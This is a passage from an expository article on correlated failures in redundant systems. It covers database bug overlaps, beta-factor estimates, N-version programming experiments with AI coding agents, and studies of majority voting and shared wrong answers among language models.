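| Interbase 6.0 and PostgreSQL 7.0 | 77 | 1 |
| Firebird 1.0 and PostgreSQL 7.2 | 65 | 2 |

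Different products shared far fewer bugs than two releases of one product. Even so, pairing the two PostgreSQL releases would have helped with 58 of the 93 bugs, partly because the newer release had broken some things that worked in the older one.

These are counts of bugs and can't be turned into failure rates. As Gashi and colleagues point out, users are more likely to report a crash than a slightly wrong result, so the reports may undercount the failures for which diversity is most useful. In the first study, the share of reproduced bugs that gave no obvious sign of failure ranged from 44 to 66 per cent, with Interbase and Microsoft SQL Server at the two extremes. An ordinary backup, which takes over only when the main database crashes, would not detect these failures.

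### Budgeting for common causes

Safety engineers often have to put a number on common causes before they have any failures to count. The usual method is the beta-factor rule. Suppose that each of two components fails with probability p when the system needs it. The rule assumes that a fraction β of these failures come from shared causes that disable both components, and that the rest are independent. Then

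P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1−β)p)².

If p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the shared causes contribute 0.0001 and the independent failures contribute 0.0009², or 0.00000081. The pair fails about once in 10,000 uses. If all failures were independent, it would fail once in a million. Almost all of the risk comes from the shared causes, so adding the second component can't cut the failure rate by more than a factor of 1/β, which here is ten.

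The rule has the same form as the imaginary model with a blind spot. Half of that model's errors came from the blind spot, so its β was 0.5. The rule is less suitable when shared difficulties make failure more likely but not certain, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, because it counts every failure as either fully shared or fully independent.

For two identical computers, β depends on what makes them fail. Suppose each has, per use, a 0.0009 chance of failing from a broken part and a 0.0001 chance of failing from a solid software fault. The software fault will stop both, so β is about 0.1. If better parts reduce hardware failures tenfold, each computer's total failure rate falls from 0.001 to 0.00019, but β rises to about 0.53. The pair still fails about once in 10,000 uses. A β estimated from the older hardware would be much too low for the new system.

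Engineers can estimate β for pumps and valves from records of past failures, or from a checklist that lowers the estimate for precautions such as separate rooms and different designs. The checklist in IEC 61508 covers only hardware. For separately written programs, experiments give a rough estimate, since β is close to the chance that a second program fails when the first has failed. That chance was about 1.8 per cent in the launch interceptor experiment, about 1 per cent for the better programs in the online contest, and 100 per cent for the most reliable of the wrong factorial programs. If each program fails once in 1,000 uses (p = 0.001), the pair fails about once in 91,000 uses when β is 1 per cent and once in 1,000 when β is 100 per cent.

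## The experiment repeated with AI-written programs

Writing three versions of a program used to require paying three teams. A language model can write another version quickly and cheaply, which removes the main practical obstacle to N-version programming but not the correlated failures that Knight and Leveson found. In mid-2026, three groups of researchers published measurements of how often AI-written programs fail on the same inputs.

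### Forty-eight programs from the 1986 specification

Ron and colleagues gave the original launch interceptor specification to coding agents instead of students. A coding agent is a language model combined with software, called a harness, that lets it create files, run commands and correct its own work. The researchers used five harnesses (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) and 23 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote the program once in each of three languages, Pascal, Python and Rust, for 69 attempts in total. The agents also received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs and the six-digit comparison function, but no advice on algorithms.

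As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random tests to qualify, and 48 of the 69 attempts succeeded. Cursor had the highest share, with all six qualifying, and Gemini had the lowest, with eight of 15. Of the 21 failed attempts, 12 never produced the required program, five produced programs that crashed immediately and four produced programs that gave a wrong output. The researchers then ran the 48 qualifying programs on the same million random inputs and counted failures as Knight and Leveson had.

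The agents' programs failed less often than the students'. Of the agents' 48 versions, 27 never failed, compared with six of the students' 27 in 1986, and the average failure rate was about 0.0004, compared with 0.0007 for the students. (Ron and colleagues write that 24 of the 1986 versions failed at least once, but Knight and Leveson's table shows 21.) The models may have had an advantage, since the specification has been public for decades and their training data may have included discussions of the problem.

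The failures still clustered. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115 expected if versions failed independently. One very bad version distorts the comparison with the tenfold excess of 1986 by raising the expected number. It failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined, and is involved in about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. Without it, the expected number would be about 31, and the observed number would still be 429.

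The AI-written programs failed less often than the students' programs of 1986, but their failures were much more likely to coincide. The published figures imply that when one randomly chosen AI-written version failed, a second had about a 15 per cent chance of failing with it, compared with 1.8 per cent in 1986.

### A mistake about circles

Nearly all the coincident failures came from one mistake. Conditions 9 and 14 test whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right way to check is to find the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many versions instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger.

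The smallest circle containing the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) has radius 5 and is centred on (5, 0). The circle that passes through all three has radius 13, because the points are almost in a straight line. If the specified radius is 8, the points fit, but a program with this fault reports that they don't. The two circles are the same only when the triangle has no angle greater than 90 degrees.

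The published failure counts and overlaps imply that 18 of the 21 failing versions were wrong on the same 419 inputs. Sixteen of those 18 failed on no other inputs. Two other versions shared a different fault that affected 10 inputs, and the last one failed only on inputs that every other version handled correctly.

Using different agents or languages did little to reduce shared failures. Among pairs in which both versions failed at least once, 63 per cent of those written in the same language failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55 per cent of those in different languages. The figures for the same agent and different agents were 65 and 55 per cent. Brilliant and colleagues had concluded from the students' programs that minor differences in the development environment would not do much to reduce faults that cause shared failures.

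Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This explanation fits the ambiguity they found in the angle conditions, which affected versions written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. It doesn't fit the circle mistake, because the specification clearly asks whether a circle of the given radius can contain the points. That mistake is more like some students forgetting the 180-degree case, and careful editing of the specification would probably not have prevented it.

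A mistake in the reference program could also make many correct versions appear to fail together. This reference program had been through only 82 unit tests, while the one used in 1986 had run on several million inputs. But 30 of the 48 versions agreed with it on the 419 inputs, and the researchers found the circle mistake when they read the code. They do not explain why none of the Rust versions failed on condition 2, which applies the same test to three consecutive points.

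### Why voting removed two-thirds of the failures

The researchers formed all 17,296 possible trios from the 48 versions and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a trio. About 68 per cent of the trios never failed, and nearly all the others failed on the same 419 inputs.

We can see what the vote achieved by separating the circle mistake from everything else:

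| Source of failures | Average single version | Average trio |
|---|---|---|
| Circle mistake | 157 | 131 |
| All other faults | 230 | 0.03 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting removed almost every failure that only one version produced, including some 10,000 from the worst version, but it did little about the shared mistake. Eighteen of the 48 versions (37.5 per cent) had the circle fault. A trio fails if at least two of its members have the fault, which is true of 31 per cent of trios. With groups of five, the share would fall only to 27 per cent. A vote among all 48 would never have failed, because the 30 versions without the fault would have outvoted the 18 with it. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, θ is 0.375 on these inputs, so adding versions to the vote reduces failures, but slowly.

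If the failures had been independent, the average trio would have failed about 0.3 times in a million, so the real rate was more than 400 times higher. The threefold gain from voting was also much smaller than the 19-fold gain among the students' programs.

Ron and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Voting did help on average, but all 11 qualifying versions from OpenAI's Codex had no failures, so any one of them alone would have done better than the average trio. Nobody could have picked them out using the 200 qualifying tests, because all 48 versions passed, and voting protects a user who can't tell which version is best.

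We can't tell from the experiment how copies of one model would have voted, because each model wrote only one program in each language. If every model makes the circle mistake in about three runs out of eight, three copies of one model would do as well as three different models. But if some models always make the mistake and others never do, three copies of a model that always makes it would fail together. Researchers have to draw several programs from the same model to distinguish these possibilities.

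### Several programs from each model

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI-written programs in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust, using three kinds of prompt. They generated five programs for each combination of model, language and prompt, for a total of 900 per problem. The models included GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but none of the largest commercial systems.

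The researchers chose problems of medium difficulty, leaving out those that earlier AI-written programs had mostly got right or mostly got badly wrong. They also discarded any program that failed any of three basic tests, which removed 41 per cent of the programs. The failure rates therefore don't show how reliable AI-written code is in general. The study is more useful for comparing groups of programs.

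For that comparison, the researchers calculated "redundancy effectiveness", the share of the gain predicted under independence that voting actually achieved. A group counts as correct on a problem only if its majority is right on every test. Suppose that one program out of three is perfect and the other two each fail 3 of 30 tests, so one-third of the programs are fully correct. If the failures fell on tests at random, both faulty programs would fail a given test with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the vote would pass all 30 tests with probability 0.99³⁰, or 74 per cent. Independence therefore predicts a gain of 41 percentage points over the average single program. If the two programs actually fail on the same tests, the vote is wrong too, which is a loss of 33 points. The researchers added up the actual gains and losses over many groups and divided by the total gain that independence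 predicted.

A result of 1 means that voting worked as well as it would with independent failures, and 0 means that the vote was no better than an average member of the group. The results were:

| Members of the group | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All from the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In at least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
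| All from the same kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From at least two kinds of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Groups of three programs from copies of one model achieved about a quarter (0.27) of the gain expected if their failures were independent. Mixing models raised this to a little under half, and all twelve models did better when grouped with programs from other models. The same-model groups could still mix languages and prompts, so the fraction for copies given identical instructions is probably somewhat lower.

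The baseline treats every test as equally hard, so the shortfall includes the effects of both tests that are hard for every model and tests that are hard for one model in particular. Mixing models helps only with the second kind.

Voting made little difference in absolute terms. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. (About 68 per cent of the remaining programs passed every test, so the 0.88 figure presumably depends on how the study weights the problems.) With five versions, same-model groups had an average reliability of 0.94, against 0.91 for mixed groups. This does not contradict the table, because programs from strong models were more likely to pass the basic tests, so strong models supplied more of the same-model groups.

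No combination of models was more reliable than the best single model. The most reliable pairing, GPT-4.1-mini with gpt-oss-120b, reached 0.97, while gpt-oss-120b alone reached 0.98. The failures of gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 2.0 Flash overlapped least, and that pair achieved 0.69 of the gain predicted for five versions. But a system can achieve a large share of the possible gain and still be unreliable if its members are weak. Voting among five versions from Ministral 3 and the smallest Qwen coding model was less reliable than using an average member.

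### Prompts and edge cases

The three kinds of prompt were a direct request, a request to reason step by step and a request for an unconventional solution. Asking for an unconventional solution barely affected which tests the programs failed, and it didn't change the code much either. On a scale of structural similarity from 0 to 1, C++ programs from the same model averaged 0.76 and those from different models 0.55, while using the same kind of prompt raised similarity by only 0.02 or 0.03.

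For each pair of faulty programs, the researchers also counted the tests that both failed. On average, this count was above the number expected if the programs failed independently, by 2.04 standard deviations on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest input that the problem allows. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures coincide more on difficult inputs.

Part of this increase comes from the number of tests. The score equals the correlation between two programs' failures multiplied by √(T−1), where T is the number of tests. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and an average of about 21 edge cases, so two programs that fail on exactly the same tests score 3 on the ordinary tests and about 4.4 on the edge cases. The averages are roughly 68 and 77 per cent of these maximum scores, a much smaller increase. The difference between same-model and different-model pairs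 grew from 0.36 to 0.78, more than the extra tests would explain, so edge cases do seem to bring out mistakes typical of a particular model.

### The same fault behind different failures

The researchers read about 650 partly correct programs for 15 of the problems to learn why they failed. Where programs failed on the same tests, the cause was usually easy to see. For one problem, 254 programs ran out of time on large inputs. They used a method whose running time grows with the input, although a formula gives the answer in one step. Four models wrote 209 of them, and the strongest models wrote none.

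More surprisingly, programs that failed on different tests often had the same fault. In one problem, the programs had to work out which values on a grid are connected. The 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of using overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, without looking at how the values were arranged. One small Qwen model wrote 11 of the 34.

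Nogueira and colleagues describe this as an illusion of diversity. When the programs vote on an output, though, their diversity is real as long as they fail on different inputs. A new mix of inputs could still make such programs fail together, and the earlier tests would not have revealed this risk.

### Pairs of AI-written and human-written programs

Almeida and colleagues took three problems from the online contest that van der Meulen and Revilla had used, including the one about the longest halving-and-tripling sequence. They compared 19,070 programs written by people with 40,500 written by language models. The models wrote in C, C++, Java and Pascal, and made 100 attempts at each problem for every combination of settings.

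The researchers studied 1-out-of-2 systems. They measured the improvement ratio, which is the average failure rate of single programs divided by the average rate at which pairs fail together. As in the earlier work, they removed the least reliable programs step by step and recalculated the ratio each time. If two programs each fail with probability p and their failures are independent, the pair fails with probability p², so the ratio is 1/p.

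For the sequence problem, when the average failure rate was one in ten million, pairing AI-written programs reduced it about 11,500-fold, and pairing human-written programs reduced it 1,900-fold. Both reductions are far smaller than the ten-million-fold reduction expected if the programs failed independently.

Ratios this extreme depend more on the size of the collection than on diversity. A program that fails one of the 5,000 tests has a failure rate of 0.0002, so the average can be as low as one in ten million only if nearly all the remaining programs are perfect. For example, a collection might have 1,000 programs, one of them faulty. If we draw two at random and allow the same program to come up twice, as Eckhardt and Lee's formula does, the pair fails only when both draws pick the faulty one. The ratio is then 1,000, whatever the fault is, and it would be 10,000 with one faulty program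 in 10,000.

Several of the published improvement ratios almost exactly match the number of programs in the collection that passed every test. For a problem about the prime factors of factorials, Almeida and colleagues report a 2,093-fold improvement for human-written programs and a 1,206-fold improvement for AI-written ones, and conclude that the human programs are more diverse at high reliability. But 2,091 human-written and 1,205 AI-written programs passed every test, so the apparent human advantage seems to come from having more programs. The 11,500-fold figure for the sequence problem likewise matches a collection in which 11,503 programs passed every test.

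At higher failure rates, the collection's size matters less and the ratios are more informative. With an average failure rate of one in 10,000 on the sequence problem, the improvement was 168-fold for human-written programs and about 3,300-fold for AI-written ones. Independent failures would give a 10,000-fold improvement. People's mistakes on this problem clearly coincided more often than the models' did.

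The test inputs suggest why. On 3,725 of the 5,000 inputs, programs written by people failed about 43 per cent of the time, while those from commercial models failed about 2.5 per cent of the time. Each input had a first number from 1 to 100 and a second from 1 to 50, and the first is larger in exactly 3,725 of the possible combinations. These are the inputs that so many people had got wrong in the earlier study. Programs from the openly available models also failed often on them. Weaker models therefore seem to have made the same mistake as people, while the commercial ones mostly avoided it.

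Almeida and colleagues call pairs drawn from a single collection "homogeneous", but their AI collection mixes programs from 14 models. Many of its pairs combine programs from two different models, and the published ratios do not report same-model pairs separately. The 3,300-fold improvement therefore doesn't measure how well two copies of one model would protect against each other's failures.

### Unequal partners and temperature

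Pairing one human-written program with one AI-written program usually worked better than pairing two of the same kind. On the sequence problem, with an average failure rate of one in 10,000, mixed pairs improved reliability about 6,300-fold, nearly twice as much as pairs of AI-written programs. Littlewood and Miller's theory predicts this when different inputs are hard for each kind of program.

But an improvement ratio can mislead if one program is much weaker than the other. Suppose one program fails once in 10 uses and another once in 100,000, independently of each other. The pair fails once in a million uses. Their average individual failure rate is about 0.05, so the improvement ratio is 50,000, yet the pair is only ten times more reliable than the good program alone.

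Almeida and colleagues give a similar explanation for their most extreme result, a ratio of more than 2.9 million for human-written programs paired with programs from the openly available models. If the programs failed independently, the ratio at that failure rate would be 100,000. They warn that almost all of the pair's reliability came from the human-written program. Their method compares collections with equal average failure rates, which should limit this effect, so the ratio may also be so high because few coincident failures were left to count.

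Mixed pairs like these may become harder to find. The human-written programs date from before language models were widely used, and Campos (2026), in *Revisiting Software Diversity with LLMs*, asks how many solutions people still write without AI help. João Campos worked on both this study and the one with twelve models.

The researchers also varied the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5. Higher temperatures produced fewer working programs. For a problem about whether one number divides a factorial, the count fell from 3,723 to 1,964. But when the researchers paired working programs written at the same temperature, the improvement ratio for two of the three problems was highest at temperature 1.5, reaching 3.5 and 4.7. For the third problem, it stayed near 1.15.

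These groups also combined several models, so the result doesn't necessarily show that randomness makes copies fail more independently. A higher temperature might eliminate more programs from weak models than from strong ones. The remaining programs would then be more reliable on average, and that alone can raise the ratio. When the researchers paired AI-written programs with human-written ones, temperature made no difference. Neither of the other two studies varied the temperature, so they can't settle the question.

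### Does a different programming language help?

The three studies differ in design, which explains some of the differences in their results.

| | Ron and colleagues | Nogueira and colleagues | Almeida and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | One program with 15 conditions | 224 contest problems | Three contest problems |
| Programs per model with the same settings | 1 | 5 per problem | 100 per problem |
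| System | Majority of three | Majority of three or five | Pair that fails only if both fail |
| Separate result for copies of one model | No | Yes | No |

The studies disagree most about programming languages. In the launch interceptor experiment, changing the language made almost no difference, since the same 419 coincident failures appeared among the Pascal versions, the Python versions and the Rust versions. Shape of Code also reports no significant differences between the three languages in these results. In the study of 224 problems, mixing languages raised the share of the predicted gain from 0.37 to 0.44, less than half the effect of mixing models. Almeida and colleagues report a far larger effect. On the sequence problem, with an average failure rate of one in 20,000, pairing AI-written C++ and Java programs gave an improvement ratio of 44,378, compared with 4,790 for pairs drawn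 from the whole AI collection.

The last comparison favours the mixed pairs. When both programs come from one collection, a program can be paired with itself, which can't happen when one is in C++ and the other in Java. This difference matters more as fewer faulty programs remain. The C++ and Java collections may also contain programs from a different mix of models. If so, part of the benefit comes from the models and not the languages. The ratio is more than twice what independence would give, and it didn't hold for the other problems.

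The kind of mistake probably matters as well. A wrong idea about circles produces the same wrong answer in any language, but a whole number too large for its variable will cause a failure in C and not in Python, where whole numbers can be as long as memory allows. Mixing languages can help with the second kind of mistake, which may be more common in short arithmetic problems than in the launch interceptor program.

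Requiring a less common language also reduces the share of usable programs. On the sequence problem, 66 per cent of the models' Pascal programs did not compile or failed every test, compared with about 15 per cent in the other three languages. Pascal also had the lowest success rate in the launch interceptor experiment, where 13 of 23 Pascal programs qualified, compared with 18 of 23 in Python.

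## Shared wrong answers within one model and across models

Many uses of language models produce a short answer, such as a number, a letter or a verdict, instead of a program. Short answers are easy to vote on. They also let researchers check whether models that get the same question wrong give the same wrong answer, which can then win the vote.

### Taking the most common answer

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the standard way of voting among copies. The model answers the same question many times with sampling on, writing out its reasoning before each answer (chain-of-thought prompting). The method then selects the most common final answer, whatever reasoning led to it. With 40 runs per question, it improved arithmetic results for all four models in the original experiments. For PaLM-540B, a Google model, it raised the score on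 a set of school arithmetic problems from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

Voting across repeated runs of a model relies on right answers being more concentrated than wrong ones. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that several lines of reasoning can lead to the same correct answer, while mistakes tend to scatter. But as the number of runs grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives it, so the vote settles on the model's most probable answer, right or wrong. Accuracy therefore rises steadily with the number of runs only on questions where the model's most probable answer is correct, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes the rise as general.

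Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, had already found exceptions. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answer several sets of multiple-choice questions. On a set of 500 factual claims to verify, the accuracy of a vote among runs rose at first and then fell as the number of runs increased from 2 to 1,000. For one claim, the model gave the right answer 34 per cent of the time and a particular wrong answer 56 per cent. A vote among 100 runs on that claim therefore has only about a 1 per cent chance of being right.

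Chen and colleagues attribute this to the mixture of easy and hard questions, as with the imaginary model that has a wrong leaning. Such a mixture can also make accuracy fall first and rise later. Suppose that each run gets 40 per cent of the questions right 65 per cent of the time, and the rest right only 10 per cent of the time. A single run scores 32 per cent overall, and a vote among three scores 30 per cent. With more runs, accuracy on the hard questions can fall only slightly further, while accuracy on the easy ones keeps rising, so the overall score eventually climbs to 40 per cent. A test that stopped at three runs would wrongly suggest that voting does not help. Chen and colleagues found that they could estimate the best number of runs from a small sample of questions, but this requires knowing the right answers to the sample.

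### Confident agreement on a wrong answer

Developers often treat the size of the majority as a measure of confidence. If 45 of 50 runs agree, the system accepts the answer, and if only 20 agree, it refers the question to a person or a more expensive model. Ding (2026) tested this practice in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, using data that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected for an assignment. The participants used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, and ran each question 50 times, which produced 265,000 answers. Half of the answers were to four-option, graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond test, and half were to problems from AIME, a mathematics contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

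Agreement was a weak sign of correctness. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that more agreement always goes with more correct answers. GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other the most. In 77 per cent of its sets of 50 answers to science questions, at least 40 answers were the same, but the majority answer in those sets was wrong 48 per cent of the time. The published figures imply that the majority answer was wrong about 65 per cent of the time in the other sets, so high agreement was some evidence of correctness, but not nearly enough to justify accepting an answer unchecked. When the mini version wrote out its reasoning first, its high-agreement answers were wrong only 28 per cent of the time.

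More runs would not correct these mistakes, because θ is at least 0.8 on any question where four-fifths of the runs give the same wrong answer. Rewording the prompt may not help much either. The participants wrote their own prompts, yet on 28 per cent of the science questions GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who asked, and on 50 per cent it was confidently wrong for at least one. The 28 per cent figure would probably have been lower if more people had asked each question, since an average of only 2.5 did.

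Some of the agreement came from the layout of the questions. Ding put the options for 48 questions in different orders and found that GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order for only 56 per cent of them, and GPT-4.1 mini's for 35 per cent. Both models chose option D about 15 per cent of the time, whatever it contained. When all copies get the options in the same order, this kind of bias pushes them towards the same answer. Shuffling the options between runs is an easy way to prevent that, but it doesn't correct errors in what the model has learned.

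GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and does not reason at length unless prompted to, so the 48 per cent figure is a poor guide to current models. In a smaller check with ten runs per question, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 had high agreement on 88 per cent of the science questions and was wrong on 36 per cent of those. Agreement can still save money. When Ding simulated stopping once the runs reached a consensus, the error rate stayed the same with 60 per cent fewer runs.

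### A million steps without an error

Voting among copies can work extremely well if the model is rarely wrong on any part of the task. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Models that tried to write out the whole solution in one run had managed only five or six disks.

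Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a new worker, always a run of GPT-4.1-mini. The worker received the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy for finding the next move. The strategy alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. The worker returned a move and the resulting position, and the system passed both to the next worker.

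For each move, the system collected answers from separate runs until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose that each run is right with probability p and that all wrong runs give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)ᵏ).

If each run is wrong about once in 1,000 steps, roughly the error rate in this experiment, a system that uses one run per step has practically no chance of completing a million steps without an error. With a lead of two votes, the system makes about one error in a million steps and finishes without an error 35 per cent of the time. With a lead of three, it makes about one error in a billion steps and finishes without an error 99.9 per cent of the time. Each extra vote of lead makes errors about 1,000 times rarer, so a much longer task needs only a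 few more votes per step. In the experiment, the system solved the puzzle without an error.

Before the vote, the system also rejected any response that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and used another run instead of trying to repair the answer. Long responses often came from runs that had become confused and kept repeating the same arguments. Beyond about 700 tokens, roughly one response in ten was wrong. Such responses were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but they clustered on particular steps. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two steps in the whole puzzle. The actual number was much higher without the filter, and the filter reduced it.

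The clustering became visible only over a million steps. An earlier check ran the same 10,000 steps twice, and no step went wrong both times. But with an error rate of one in 1,000, independence predicts only 0.01 such steps, so even a tenfold excess would probably have gone unnoticed.

The hardest move, step 10,241, needed 18 votes. The correct move was to put disk 2 on top of disk 13. Some runs read one of the stacks from the wrong end, mistook its bottom disk for the top one, and moved disk 13 there instead. The two leading wrong answers both proposed this move but described the resulting position differently, so the system counted them as separate candidates. If it had compared only the moves, it would have combined their votes and the vote would have been closer.

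The puzzle suits voting because its steps are much alike and θ is low on nearly all of them, which is close to the case of even errors. On a step where runs gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, the voting rule would choose that answer 77 per cent of the time. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that one such step can ruin a long task, and suggest rewording the prompt between votes or mixing models.

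The researchers also supplied the strategy and chose how to divide the task, so the experiment tested only how reliably copies follow a plan. A mistaken plan would affect every copy that received it. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, the model also broke the problems into steps, with votes on each stage. It solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent of those with six-digit numbers. Most tasks people give language models are much harder to break into steps that each have one clearly correct answer.

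### Different models, same wrong answers

The obvious remedy for a mistake that all the copies share is to use another model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how different the available models were. They collected answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and, for each pair of models, looked only at the questions both got wrong.

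| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | If wrong options were picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, from Stanford | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The random rate is lower on Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options instead of four, and nearly every pair of models exceeded it. In the most extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both missed, so a customer who bought both as protection against errors would have gained almost nothing. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

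They then estimated what made some pairs more alike than others. Having the same developer added about 7 percentage points to a pair's agreement on Hugging Face and 2 points on HELM. Having the same basic architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. On HELM, two models of average accuracy from different developers agreed on about 60 per cent of their shared errors, compared with about 74 per cent if both were one standard deviation more accurate. The same difference in accuracy added only about 5 points on Hugging Face. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that allows for differences in accuracy.

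Firms that never coordinate can still reject the same applicants if their models make similar judgments. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants received no interview from any firm, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of the difference is reasonable, since employers should agree about clearly unsuitable candidates. But when one model misjudges an applicant, other models are likely to make the same mistake.

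### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* that shared errors can make a majority vote among different models less accurate than the best single model. They asked 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, answered 90.5 per cent correctly (29 wrong), while a majority vote among all 15 scored 84.3 per cent (48 wrong). At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting gives no way to tell which one.

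The vote beat the average model, which scored about 75 per cent, but four of the 15 models scored higher than the vote. One reason is that all models' votes counted equally, even though the weakest model scored only 58 per cent. Equal weighting can't be the whole explanation, because if 15 models with these scores had failed independently, a majority would have been right about 98 per cent of the time. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues give no chance baseline for this figure, so it isn't comparable with the HELM result.

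They also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer, and found that the groups reflected ability more than developer. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But this comparison includes correct answers, and Gemini and Opus scored so highly that they had to agree on at least 77 per cent of the questions, even if their mistakes had nothing in common. The grouping is therefore weak evidence that strong models share errors.

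### Tempting options and wrong answer keys

A figure such as 60 per cent can exaggerate how alike two models are, because the random rate assumes that all the wrong options are equally attractive. Writers of multiple-choice questions try to include a tempting wrong option. Suppose that one wrong option attracts 80 per cent of wrong answers and the other two 10 per cent each. When both are wrong, two models that err independently will then pick the same option 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66 per cent of the time, twice the random rate.

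Flawed questions also produce shared wrong answers. The ten hardest questions on Colombian law included two about a document that the models had not received and one about a court ruling too recent for their training data. Another had "thirty percent (10%)" as an answer choice. In Ding's comparison of GPT-4.1 with three Claude models, all four got the same six of 46 science questions wrong. On one of these, every model chose D although the answer key listed B, and the key may well be wrong.

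Errors in a test's answer key can also make accurate models look more alike than weak ones. If the key to a 1,000-question test is wrong on 20 questions, and every model answers those 20 correctly, every model is marked wrong on them. Two weak models might both miss 180 other questions and give the same wrong answer to a third of them, as chance predicts. They would then agree on 80 of 200 apparent errors, or 40 per cent. Two strong models might both miss only 30 other questions and also give the same wrong answer to a third. They would agree on 30 of 50 apparent errors, or 60 per cent, although their real mistakes are no more alike than the weak pair's.

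Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for both problems. They gave ten sets of questions to 38 models, five times each. For each pair of models, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer among the cases where at least one was wrong. They compared this with a baseline that reflected how often the other 36 models' wrong answers to the same question coincided. A tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key makes those models' wrong answers coincide too, which raises the baseline, so agreement above it is specific to the pair.

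Most groups of models still showed some excess. On a scale where 0 is the baseline and 1 is complete agreement, the excess averaged roughly 0.09 to 0.17, depending on how different the two models' ordinary writing was. To measure that difference, Tieman and Markou collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They ran the responses through a file-compression program, because two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together. They then subtracted the part of the result that came only from which characters the texts contained.

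The pairs of models whose writing differed most had about half as much excess agreement as the pairs whose writing was most alike. Differences in the meaning of the responses made almost no difference, with an excess of 0.141 for the pairs most similar in meaning and 0.139 for the least similar. Greater differences in writing went with less excess agreement on all ten sets of questions after allowing for accuracy, though the correlation was modest, averaging −0.22. Comparing models' writing might help a designer choose models for a vote without knowing how their developers trained them, but nobody has yet tested whether a vote among models chosen this way makes fewer mistakes.

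The correction is right for deciding whether two particular models are unusually alike, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether a vote will work. A wrong option that every model tends to choose is a common cause of failure, and it defeats the vote as surely as a fault in shared weights. But an error in the answer key distorts only the measurement. A town that asks about its bridge has no answer key, so if all the models give the true answer, the town receives it.

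### Are more accurate models more alike?

The programming results seem to conflict with the finding that accurate models share more errors. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, the most reliable model belonged to the pair whose failures overlapped least, and the strongest models avoided a mistake that many other programs shared. This suggests that stronger models are less alike in their errors, though it is weaker evidence than a comparison of hundreds of models.

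Part of the conflict comes from what the researchers measured. Kim, Garg and colleagues consider only questions that both models got wrong and ask whether the answers match. The code study asks whether two programs fail on the same tests, and ignores whether their wrong outputs match. The two measures can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example with 1,000 questions:

| | Two weaker models | Two stronger models |
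|---|---|---|
| Questions each gets wrong | 400 | 100 |
| Both wrong, if independent | 160 | 10 |
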